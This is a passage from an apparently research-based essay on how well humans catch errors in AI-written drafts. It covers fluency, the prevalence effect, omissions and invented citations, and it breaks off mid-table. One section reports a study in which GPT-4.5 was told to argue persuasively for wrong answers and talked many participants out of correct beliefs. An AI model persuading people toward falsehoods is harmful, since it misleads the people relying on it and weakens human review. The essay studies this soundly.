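To test whether fluency affects how people review AI claims, researchers would have to give them smooth and clumsy versions of the same claims, with the same facts, length, detail and confidence. If fluency matters in the way the older studies suggest, people would flag fewer statements in the smooth version, whether true or false. Their criterion for flagging a statement would rise, while d′, which measures how well they tell false statements from true ones, might hardly change.

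Zhang and colleagues instead kept fluency constant in an experiment published in September 2026. They prepared short academic summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing, some accurate and some invented. The invented summaries, whose details included a fictional Hua Dynasty, matched the accurate ones in length, tone and scholarly style. Each of 81 participants rated three summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). One summary had no label, one had an AI label, and one displayed how many of its claims had support.

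Without a label, the average rating was 6.28 for fabrications and 5.78 for true text (p = .43). Zhang and colleagues conclude that people treated fluency as if it were truth. But a non-significant difference does not show that the ratings are equal. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from about 1.7 points in favour of the fabrications to about 0.7 points in favour of the true text. People might therefore have had some ability to tell true text from fabrications that an experiment of this size could not detect.

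The topics are a bigger problem, because the unlabelled true text was always about quantum computing and the unlabelled fabrications never were. With the AI label it was the other way round.

| | Fabricated | True |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 (silk and matcha) | 5.78 (quantum computing) |
| AI label | 5.04 (quantum computing) | 6.70 (silk and matcha) |

Quantum computing got the lower rating in both rows, once when the text was true and once when it was false. We would see almost exactly these four averages if people rated anything about quantum computing 1.1 points lower, rated true text 0.6 points higher, and took off 0.2 points for the AI label. Four averages are too few to test this explanation, but they fit it as well as they fit the idea that people could not tell true from false.

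Some participants said they judged the texts by the writing. One found them "believable and well written", and another went by how they were worded and how they flowed. These remarks are the study's most direct evidence that fluency influenced the ratings, but they don't show how the same people would have rated a clumsily written version of the texts.

In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) also describe a "fluency trap", based on 918 judgments of news fragments in which people thought text from GPT-4 looked more human than text from six other models. The researchers did not measure how fluent the texts were. GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, scored much closer to the other models than to GPT-4, which would be odd if fluency alone determined how human a text looked. Like the authorship results described earlier, the finding does not show whether people believed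 the text.

### Detail, confidence and argument

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the text of AI responses, using two levels of detail and three of confidence. Their 304 participants rated how likely a claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read an AI response and rated the claim or opinion again. Detailed responses had at least two citations, two facts and two statistics, while plain ones had one citation, one fact and at most one statistic. The least confident responses contained phrases such as "I'm not sure", the most confident contained words such as "undoubtedly", and the middle ones contained neither.

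Beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after very confident ones. A confident tone therefore helped, but only up to a point. Extra detail added about 3.7 points according to the statistical model. (The paper prints the same average, 11.6, for both levels of detail, which must be a mistake.)

These findings do not isolate the effect of fluency, because a response with more citations and statistics is also longer, appears to offer more evidence, and may even be harder to read. Giving weight to evidence is also sensible. In the fact-checking half of the experiment, the AI was always right, and participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 80% after they read its answers. The study does not show whether two invented citations would make a false claim equally convincing, which a reviewer would need to know.

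In nearly 10% of the study's trials, participants misread which side the AI was on, so some errors that researchers count as false beliefs may be misreadings. A reviewer who approves a false sentence may likewise have misunderstood it, rather than understood and believed it.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026), participants answered 30 two-choice reasoning questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible. In the first four discussions, it argued every time for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

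The third experiment had 420 participants. The fifth question was one that each participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The AI always argued for the wrong answer. Half of the participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer.

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
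|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers shown after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, correct answers shown after each question | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, correct answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

Participants who saw the correct answers learned to discount a bad adviser. Those who did not see them trusted an adviser that was always wrong about as much as one that was always right (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance). Most reviewers are closer to the second group, because they seldom find out whether a sentence they approved was true.

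Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of participants and one-line hints persuaded 17%. Fluency probably doesn't explain that gap, because a sentence that names the right answer is already very easy to read. The conversations added arguments, length and a chance to answer objections, and the successful ones tended to include flattery. In the fourth experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. The human advisers probably wrote less smoothly than GPT-4.5 in a five-minute chat, but they may also have argued less well.

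Knowledge gave some protection here too. In the first discussion of the first two experiments, before the AI had any track record, participants felt very sure of their answers to the questions. When the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded 84% if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On questions where participants had felt unsure, it was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong.

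The participants were not reviewing a draft, and they were not allowed to look anything up. An AI system drafting a letter is also not instructed to talk the doctor out of a correct belief, although training that rewards convincing answers could push it somewhat in that direction. The closest equivalent in review is a doctor who doubts the sentence about the cough, asks the AI whether it is sure, and gets three well-argued paragraphs defending the sentence.

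## Why rare errors are missed more often

As an AI system improves, reviewers read more correct sentences between errors. This could make the remaining errors harder to catch, because people searching for something tend to miss a larger share of it when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. They used crowded displays of objects, somewhat like the X-ray images that airport baggage screeners see. According to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), people missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in a hundred did. In 2013 Wolfe and other colleagues found that newly trained airport screeners also missed a larger share of threats when threats were rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence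 effect with probe trials* (2026) cites similar findings for drivers watching for hazards on the road.

The most realistic evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 test cases, half of them with cancer, to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session. According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. Rarity may not explain the whole gap. False alarms in the session presumably didn't send healthy women for more tests, so the radiologists had less reason to hesitate before marking a case as suspicious.

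Some studies of medical images have found no such effect. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 study by Gur and colleagues. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) also found no effect, perhaps because its task was easy.

### Stricter thresholds, shorter searches and hasty answers

When targets are rare, a person may look at one but want more evidence before reporting it, or may stop searching before reaching it. *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) found signs of both. As targets became rarer, people needed more evidence to report one and decided sooner that a display contained no target, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) stayed the same. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* supports the second cause, reporting that people look at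 fewer objects per display when targets are rare. Looking at fewer objects leaves fewer chances for false alarms as well as hits, which may be why d′ does not fall.

The two causes would look different in Maria Keller's case. A doctor with a strict criterion might read "losartan 50 mg", briefly wonder whether the plan was 25 mg, and accept the dose, while a doctor who stops early would never open the record.

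Fleck and Mitroff found a third cause. Twenty people searched 1,400 displays of toys, birds, fruit and clothes for a tool. The researchers told them to treat the tools like dangerous items in an airport, and said before each set of displays whether tools would be common or rare. Ten participants could answer only once per display.

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
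| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.37 |

The last two columns are calculated from the group averages, and they are rough because these people made only about 17 false alarms in total. Only the criterion seems to change, with people requiring more and more evidence before reporting a tool.

But the other ten participants could press a key during the next display to reverse their last answer. At 2% prevalence, they first missed 27% of the tools, but their corrections cut that to 10%. They had seen many of the tools but had pressed the "no" key too quickly, after hundreds of displays where "no" was right. A rise in c therefore doesn't prove that people weighed the evidence and found it too weak.

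Such slips probably matter most when people approve short items every few seconds, as they might with AI-written product labels. An undo button would help there. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that slips explain misses in radiology, where people spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. The later mammography study suggests that rarity causes misses in slower work too. People may also miss rare errors because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at 10% or 50% prevalence and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

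### The best threshold when errors are rare

A stricter criterion can be the right response to rare errors. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2, and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The fraction for values and costs in the formula for β* is then 1, so the best threshold depends only on p, the share of statements that are wrong:

ln β* = ln[(1 − p) / p]

c = ln β* / d′

miss rate = Φ(c − d′/2)

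The function Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. If half of the statements are wrong, (1 − p)/p is 1, its logarithm is 0 and c is 0. The reviewer misses Φ(−1), or about 16% of the errors. If 2% are wrong, the steps are:

(1 − p) / p = 0.98 / 0.02 = 49

ln 49 = 3.89

c = 3.89 / 2 = 1.95

miss rate = Φ(1.95 − 1) = Φ(0.95) ≈ 83%

The reviewer can tell errors from correct statements as well as before, and makes as few mistakes overall as possible, but now misses five out of six errors. The table adds an intermediate case and shows the results for 1,000 statements.

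| Statements that are wrong | c | Errors missed | Correct statements flagged | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 79 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% | 54 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 83% | 0.2% | 17 |

Suppose a hospital replaces an AI system that gets 10% of its statements wrong with one that gets 2% wrong. The share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 46% to 17%, but the number of errors that reach patients falls by more than two thirds. A manager who watches only the catch rate might conclude that the reviewers have become careless. However, a more accurate system doesn't always lead to fewer missed errors. If the share of wrong statements dropped from 50% to 35%, slightly more errors would get through (86 per 1,000 statements instead of 79), because the reviewers' threshold for flagging an error would rise enough to outweigh the drop in errors.

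Review also contributes little once errors are rare. In this calculation, the reviewer reads 1,000 statements from the better system to catch three errors.

### Is the stricter threshold a bias?

Whether the reviewer should accept that result depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If it is 49 times as bad, the two fractions in β* cancel out at 2% prevalence, and the best criterion is zero again. The reviewer would then catch 17 of the 20 errors and wrongly flag about 155 correct statements, or about nine for every error caught. That many false alarms could be worth accepting when checking drug doses, but hardly when checking the wording of a newsletter.

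A reviewer who misses most rare errors may therefore be responding sensibly to the wrong consequences. A doctor who flags a correct sentence loses a few minutes and may annoy a colleague. If the doctor passes a wrong dose, the patient bears most of the harm. Unless the employer compensates for this difference, the doctor's threshold for flagging errors will be too high for the patient's good, even if the doctor reasons perfectly about how rare errors are.

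Some evidence suggests that people adjust to the consequences of missing a target, but only partly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect.

Fleck and Mitroff's participants also seem to have been too strict about reporting a tool. With a d′ of 3.7 and 2% prevalence, a criterion of about 1.04 would give the fewest mistakes, counting misses and false alarms equally. Theirs was 1.37, even though the researchers had told them to avoid missing a tool above all. Part of that excess must come from the hasty key presses, which reflect neither a bias in weighing evidence nor a sensible strategy.

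Reviewers also have more reason to stop early when errors are rare. Suppose a second reading would find 40% of the remaining errors. If half of the pages still contain an error, the reviewer will find one about every five pages. If only one page in fifty does, the reviewer will have to reread about 125 pages to find one. Whether that is worth the time depends on how much harm a missed error would do.

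### When people do not know that errors are rare

All of this assumes that reviewers know roughly how common errors are. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 80% or 20% of the displays. The 106 people who were told after each answer whether it was right missed a larger share of the Ts and searched for less time when Ts were rarer, as usual. For the 98 people who got no feedback, and so may not have known how common Ts were, lower prevalence had no reliable effect on misses but increased false alarms.

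Cox suggests that people without feedback suspect they are missing targets and start to accept weaker evidence. Earlier research found that when examples of a category become rarer, people broaden the category to include things they would have left out before. Similarly, a reviewer whose AI system no longer gets doses wrong might start to flag clumsy phrases as errors.

*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal in a task that involves AI more directly. It shows that when an AI system decides the easy cases and passes the hard ones to a person, the person's cases can be nearly all of one kind. In the experiment, 226 people classified 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without feedback and without being told how many of each to expect. In the group where 90% of the galaxies were smooth, people recognised 86% of the rare non-smooth ones but only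 62% of the smooth ones. People given an even mix recognised 72% of the smooth ones.

Those figures mean that people in the first group called about 43% of the galaxies non-smooth, when only 10% were. They answered as if they expected a nearly even split. Pesenti and colleagues compare these participants to students who doubt a correct answer on a multiple-choice test because they have just ticked "B" four times in a row.

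People can learn that targets are rare without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none and still found a strong prevalence effect, but they had announced the prevalence in advance. The effect seems to depend on whether people know or believe that targets are rare. Since reviewers of AI output seldom get feedback, their beliefs about the error rate may come from the vendor's accuracy claims, news stories about hallucinations, or a long run of good drafts. One reviewer could easily overestimate the rate while another reviewer of the same system underestimates it.

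### Rare cells and groups of reviewers

An obvious remedy for misses is to have several people check the same item. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested this on people who label images used to train AI systems. They first reanalysed experiments in which students judged whether white blood cells were blasts, a cancerous type. The students knew what share of the cells were blasts. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the blasts on average.

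The researchers then drew seven students' answers at random for each image and took the majority view. This reduced errors in most conditions but increased misses at 10% prevalence. They explain why with a group of three. If each person independently has a probability q of being right, the majority is right with probability:

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

When each reviewer's chance of catching an error, q, is below one half, a majority vote of independent reviewers is less likely to catch it than a single reviewer. The difference is small when q is just below one half. Seven independent reviewers who each miss 51.1% of errors would miss about 52% by majority vote, slightly more than one reviewer working alone.

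Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Blasts made up 20% of the images to be labelled. These were mixed with other images that had known answers, and after each of those, users learned whether they had been right. Blasts made up either 20% or 50% of these feedback images, depending on the user. Some users answered yes or no, and others gave the probability that the cell was a blast.

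With balanced feedback, users missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, both individually and in groups of nine, which looks like a change of criterion. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect in 2007, including two people searching together, and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Those bursts also increased false alarms.

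Recalibration worked better, but only for groups. It uses the images with known answers to learn how far a set of probabilities tends to be off, and corrects the rest accordingly:

ln[new / (1 − new)] = a × ln[old / (1 − old)] + b

Here a stretches or compresses the probabilities, and b moves them all up or down. With a = 1 and b = 1.67, for example, a probability of 36% becomes 75%. The researchers estimated a and b for each user, and then for the averages of nine users' corrected answers. The table shows the results for users whose feedback contained 20% blasts.

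| Who judged each image | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, recalibrated | 58% | 3% |
| Nine people voting yes or no | 28% | under 3% |
| Average of nine recalibrated people | about 55% | under 3% |
| The same average, recalibrated again | 9% | 3% |

Correcting each person's probabilities led to more misses. Epping and colleagues say that individual recalibration can overcorrect, but the increase may have a simpler explanation, based on the criterion formula. The midpoints of the ranges in the first row give a d′ of about 1.5 and a criterion of 0.42. At 20% prevalence, if misses and false alarms are weighted equally, the best criterion would be about 0.94. That implies 58% misses and 5% false alarms, almost exactly the rates that recalibration produced. Recalibration made people's probabilities more accurate, and when blasts are rare,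 the accurate probability that an uncertain cell is a blast is usually below 50%.

This is also relevant to whether the prevalence effect is a bias. The platform ranked users who answered yes or no by their accuracy, so a miss hurt their ranking no more than a false alarm did. By that standard, they were flagging too many cells. Their misses are worrying because a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, a difference the prizes did not reflect.

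The group average had to be corrected separately because nine people together have more evidence than any one of them. If nine people with partly different evidence each put the chance that a cell is a blast at 36%, it may well be one. In one set of group averages, about 75% of the images rated between 29% and 43% were blasts. After the second correction, the group's d′ was about 3.2, more than twice that of one person. Nine equally skilled people whose errors were unrelated could have reached about 4.4, so the users evidently made some of the same mistakes.

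The method has limits. The users chose which contests to enter and answered the same yes-or-no question about one kind of cell. Recalibration also needs a steady supply of items with known answers, which for AI text would probably mean planting errors in live work.

### Should one flag be enough?

Most organisations that use several reviewers will not ask for probabilities. They need a rule for combining flags, and the choice matters a great deal when misses are common. Suppose three reviewers each miss 70% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of correct statements, and their mistakes are independent. A majority misses an error when at least two of them do:

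0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78%

If one flag is enough to trigger a closer look, an error gets through only when all three reviewers miss it, which happens 0.7³ or 34% of the time. But this rule also produces more false alarms. At least one reviewer will flag a correct statement 1 − 0.95³ or 14% of the time, while two or more will do so only 0.7% of the time. In 1,000 statements with 20 errors, the results would be as follows.

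| Rule | Errors caught | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 6 | 49 |
| Majority of three | 4 | 7 |
| Any one of three | 13 | 140 |

One reviewer with a lower threshold for flagging errors could also catch 13 errors, but would flag about 230 correct statements. Three independent reviewers can catch as many errors with fewer false alarms, though this takes three times as much reading.

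The benefit shrinks quickly when reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose all three always miss the same 60% of errors, perhaps because these can be found only in a record that nobody opens, and each independently misses a quarter of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 70% overall, but under the single-flag rule 61% of errors get through, compared with 34% if all their misses were independent. Under majority rule, 66% get through, slightly less than with one reviewer alone.

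Reviewers of AI text probably miss many of the same errors, because a wrong word that fits the topic seems plausible to all of them and the low error rate makes them all less willing to flag an error. A third reader of the same draft may therefore add little. Giving one of the three the source, or asking one to check only figures, would reduce the overlap in what they miss.

### From images to prose

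Wolfe and colleagues (2022) suggest that missed typos, missed gorillas in attention experiments and missed targets in visual search may have something in common. This is a reason to expect reviewers to miss rare errors more often in prose too, but checking blood cells or baggage differs from checking AI drafts in ways that could change the size of the effect.

A person judging a cell makes one decision about one picture, while a reviewer of a clinical note makes dozens and has to read most of the note anyway to understand it. For the reviewer, stopping early would more often mean skimming or no longer opening the source than leaving the last paragraph unread. This could be worse than a shorter search of an X-ray, because a reviewer who no longer opens Keller's record has almost no chance of catching the wrong dose. For errors of that kind, rarity would lower d′, which it did not do in Wolfe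 and Van Wert's experiments.

Prose can also go wrong in more ways than a cell can, so a type of error may be very rare even if errors in general are not. A reviewer who often sees wrong dates could still pass a note that confuses the left knee with the right. Data from a luggage-screening phone game suggest that people miss the rarest types more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may also have been less familiar with the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the whole gap.

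Errors in real clinical text are about as rare as in the 2% example, judging by the 1.47% hallucination rate in the audit by Asgari and colleagues. In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), language models proofread 1,000 ordinary radiology reports, and physicians confirmed errors in 14. The true number may be higher, because the physicians checked only the reports a model had flagged.

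Kim and colleagues point out that earlier tests of AI proofreaders used reports with many planted errors, on the assumption that how common errors are does not affect how well a model detects them. The prevalence effect makes that assumption doubtful for human reviewers, which is another reason to treat catch rates from such tests as upper limits.

Real errors are uncommon even among the reports that an AI proofreader flags. The simplest version in Kim's study flagged 192 reports, 12 of them with a confirmed error. The best version flagged 88, 14 of them with a confirmed error. Whoever checks the flags has to find a few real errors among many false alarms, and may come to expect the next flag to be false too.

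## Errors that leave no mark on the page

Reviewers cannot find some errors by reading the draft, however carefully they read, because the information that would expose those errors is outside it. One example is the penicillin allergy that the AI left out of its note about Maria Keller. Another is a reference to a paper that does not exist, which can have a sensible title, a real journal and a plausible year, just like the genuine references around it. Distraction and low expectations can make reviewers more likely to miss such errors, but they are not the whole cause.

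### Why an absence is hard to find

In 1985 Treisman and Souther had people search for one odd circle among others. When the odd circle had a line through it and the rest were plain, people found it about equally fast however many circles there were. When the odd one was the only circle without a line, each additional circle made the search longer. Search times in such experiments roughly follow a straight line:

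time = a + b × n

Here n is the number of items on the screen, a is the time needed to see the display and respond, and b is the extra time per item. For a line that is present, b is close to zero. For a missing line, b is clearly higher, because only a line that is present attracts attention to its location.

Learning shows a similar asymmetry, called the feature-positive effect. Around 1970, Jenkins and Sainsbury found that pigeons easily learned which of two displays brought food if that display had a distinctive mark, but had great difficulty if the mark was on the other display, so that its absence signalled food. Newman, Wolff and Hearst reported a similar effect in adult humans in 1980.

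An omission in a text should be harder to find than a missing line. People searching the circles know what is missing and can see every place it could be missing from. A reviewer of the Keller note doesn't know that an allergy is missing, and the note has no gap where it should be. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to check the doctor's record or know what such notes usually contain.

It therefore matters which text the reviewer starts from. The table shows what a perfectly careful reviewer would find in the Keller note.

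| Error | Checking each detail of the draft against the record | Checking each detail of the record against the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Losartan 50 mg instead of 25 mg | Found | Found |
| Invented advice about shortness of breath | Found | Missed |
| Missing penicillin allergy | Missed | Found |

Most reviewers probably start from the draft, since they have to approve it and starting from the record takes longer. In one of several collections of medical documents used in *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the hospital records averaged 359 sentences, ten times as many as their AI summaries.

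An omission is even harder to notice when the missing fact appears elsewhere in the draft. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, located 1,791 facts in clinical notes and found that 32% appeared in more than one place. If an AI draft mentions a new medicine in its summary but leaves it out of the treatment plan, a reviewer may remember reading about it and not notice the gap. Fox and colleagues found no published figures on how often people miss such omissions.

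Repetition also makes omissions hard to plant. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, a panel of AI models confirmed only 71 of 126 attempts. Most of the others failed because the fact was still there in some form or because the note no longer read naturally.

### Do reviewers miss more omissions than other errors?

Research on how people perceive absence predicts that reviewers miss omissions more often than other errors. If so, they would be worst at catching a very common kind of error. In several audits of AI-written clinical notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors. *One note in three*, which counted errors more strictly, put their share at 23.1% and found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes.

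The study closest to everyday review is one that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports, 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from patients. Four of the drafts had serious flaws:

- a typing error in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
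- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a generic answer about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

Each of the four flaws was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports an average miss rate of two thirds. Five physicians caught the omission in the ketoacidosis reply. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, a quarter to a third of the time.

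The study is too small to show that the two rates are equal. Suppose the physicians caught 14 of 40 factual errors (two for each of 20 physicians) and 12 of 40 omissions, which roughly fits the published figures. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from omissions being caught about 15 percentage points more often to factual errors being caught about 25 points more often. The true uncertainty is greater, because there were only two examples of each kind and one of them may have been unusually easy or hard.

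The comparison also doesn't separate visible errors from invisible ones. Outdated vaccination advice reads just like current advice, so a physician has to know the current guidance or look it up to catch the error. Only the misspelled medicine was plainly visible on the page, and at least 13 physicians left that in too, though some may have noticed it and thought it harmless.

Medical Economics also reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each flaw, at least a fifth must have edited each flawed draft and still left the flaw in. An edited draft is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the medical content. Some physicians may have improved the wording while relying on the AI for the medicine.

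Bedi and colleagues measured how many omissions people find when they have the source beside the summary. Three clinicians, who also co-wrote the study, reviewed AI summaries of doctor–patient conversations and hospital stays. They highlighted every source sentence they thought was important but missing from the summary, then edited the summary. In the 38 reviews without computer assistance, they found an average of 50.4% of the omissions. Their individual averages were 70%, 63% and 20%, so the overall average is not close to any one clinician's result.

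The same clinicians removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that the source did not support. That is close to their rate for omissions, but they had instructions to look specifically for omissions. Some unsupported sentences may have disappeared by accident, because one clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch.

The 50.4% depends heavily on what counts as an omission. The researchers used GPT-5 to select which missing sentences were important, with a human-written summary as a guide. The clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and only about five of these (15%) were omissions by that standard. The source documents seem to have averaged 80 to 90 sentences, of which about ten were omissions. The clinicians therefore highlighted more than a third of the remaining sentences, which gives a d′ of only about 0.3. This is a rough calculation from averages, and the low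 result probably reflects disagreement about what is important as well as failures to notice what is missing.

Fox and colleagues call the 50.4% an optimistic upper bound. The clinicians had the source in front of them, knew they were looking for omissions and spent more than 11 minutes on each document. A doctor signing notes between appointments may have the source but lacks the other two advantages.

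The highest figures for human reviewers come from an easier task. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) had twelve radiologists proofread 100 reports, half of which contained planted errors. The table shows the radiologists' combined results for each type of error.

| Type of error | Caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong side of the body | 158 of 216 | 73% |
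| Spelling | 109 of 168 | 65% |
| Wrong or inserted words | 60 of 96 | 63% |
| Omissions | 89 of 144 | 62% |
| Others, such as wrong units or dates | 79 of 144 | 55% |

The radiologists caught omissions about as often as wrong or inserted words. Individual rates for omissions ranged from 42% to 92%. (The abstract gives 25% for one junior radiologist, but the detailed results show that nobody caught fewer than 5 of 12.) The four senior radiologists caught 75% of the omissions and 88% of the wrong or inserted words, while the four residents caught 44% and 41%.

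Many of these omissions, however, could be detected from the report alone. In one of the study's examples, the findings describe swollen, fluid-filled sinuses but the conclusion says "Normal study", so a radiologist can catch the error by comparing the two sections. Leaving out "no" before "fracture" can create a similar contradiction. The Keller note contains no contradiction that would reveal the missing allergy.

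These human studies do not show whether people are especially bad at noticing omissions, because none of them compared how often people notice that a fact is missing with how often they notice that the same fact is wrong. AI models that check clinical notes do seem to have this weakness. Fox and colleagues found them much better at detecting added or altered details than missing ones.

The circle experiments might not predict what reviewers miss, for two reasons. First, reviewers also need the source to find many other errors. A reviewer who never opens Keller's record will miss the wrong dose as well as the missing allergy, and one who compares the two texts in both directions can find both. Second, a missing line mainly slows people down, and they can usually find the plain circle if they keep looking. Reviewers might therefore be worse at catching omissions than other errors only when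 they are short of time. Researchers could test this by removing a fact from some copies of a draft and altering it in others, giving some reviewers ten minutes and others two, and counting misses and false alarms for both kinds of error.

### Invented references

An invented reference can look exactly like a real one. Topaz and colleagues (*The Lancet*, 2026) checked about 97.1 million references in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026).

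| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The share of affected papers thus rose about tenfold. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search covered only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for scientific papers.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the suspicious references combined plausible titles and author names with identifiers from unrelated papers. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

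Zhao and colleagues covered more subjects in another 2026 study. They estimated that the rate of fabricated references in 2025 was 0.21% on the biology archive bioRxiv, 0.27% in the biomedical archive that Topaz and colleagues searched, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which is used mainly by social scientists and lawyers. The two teams counted differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

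Specialists in AI make the same mistake. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined 50 survey papers about AI and identified 13 references as fabricated. Seven were in one paper, four in another and one each in two more. At least one was unconvincing, because it named its author as "The AI Guy". The survey containing that reference also added two invented co-authors to another reference. Their names appeared again on a paper for which no record exists. A reader who checked only whether the titles were familiar could have missed the invented names.

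*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites a database of more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings. In the best-known one, *Mata v. Avianca*, a court penalised lawyers for citing cases that did not exist. The database contains only incidents that somebody discovered, so it can't show how many invented cases have gone unnoticed or what share of filings contain one.

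### Why expertise and care are not enough

A specialist who reads a list of references will recognise some of them. The rest may be fabricated, or they may be real papers that the specialist has never come across. Suppose that a share p of the references are fabricated, and that the specialist recognises a share r of the genuine ones and none of the fabricated ones. The probability that an unfamiliar reference is fabricated is then:

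P(fabricated | unfamiliar) = p / [p + (1 − p) × (1 − r)]

If 2% of the references are fabricated and the specialist recognises 30% of the genuine ones, the result is:

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.7) = 2.8%

Not recognising the reference barely raises the probability above the original 2%. Even for a specialist who recognised 80% of genuine references, the probability would be only 9%. If someone instead searches for the reference in a database that contains 99% of genuine papers and finds nothing, the same formula, with 0.99 in place of r, gives 67%. A single failed search is not proof, but it is much stronger evidence than a specialist's failure to recognise the title.

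Reading the list more carefully doesn't help if the fabricated references look the same as the genuine ones, because d′, the measure of how well a reviewer can distinguish them, is zero. A more suspicious reviewer would flag more of both. Reviewers can only tell them apart with new information.

Expertise helps more with omissions, because it can suggest what to look for. A doctor knows that a note about a change of medicine should mention allergies, and may notice that this one doesn't. But the doctor can't tell from the note alone whether Keller has no allergies or the AI left one out.

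A lawyer reviewing a brief written by a legal AI tool may notice at once that it does not cite the leading case on a point, but only if they already know the case, because nothing in the brief shows that it is missing. Williams therefore goes slightly too far in arguing that reviewing such a tool's output can never reveal an omission, and that a lawyer would have to redo the work to find it.

### What looking things up adds

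*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether search results help people judge the accuracy of AI answers. It followed up the earlier study in which one minor hallucination was that the sun has a pale violet hue. In the experiment, 560 people in the United States each read nine AI answers to general questions and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. Three answers were genuine, three contained minor hallucinations and three contained major ones.

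One group saw only the questions and answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question beside the answer. A third group ran a search themselves, using a ready-made query they could change, and had to upload a picture of the results.

| Average accuracy rating | Genuine | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
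| Results shown beside the answer | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
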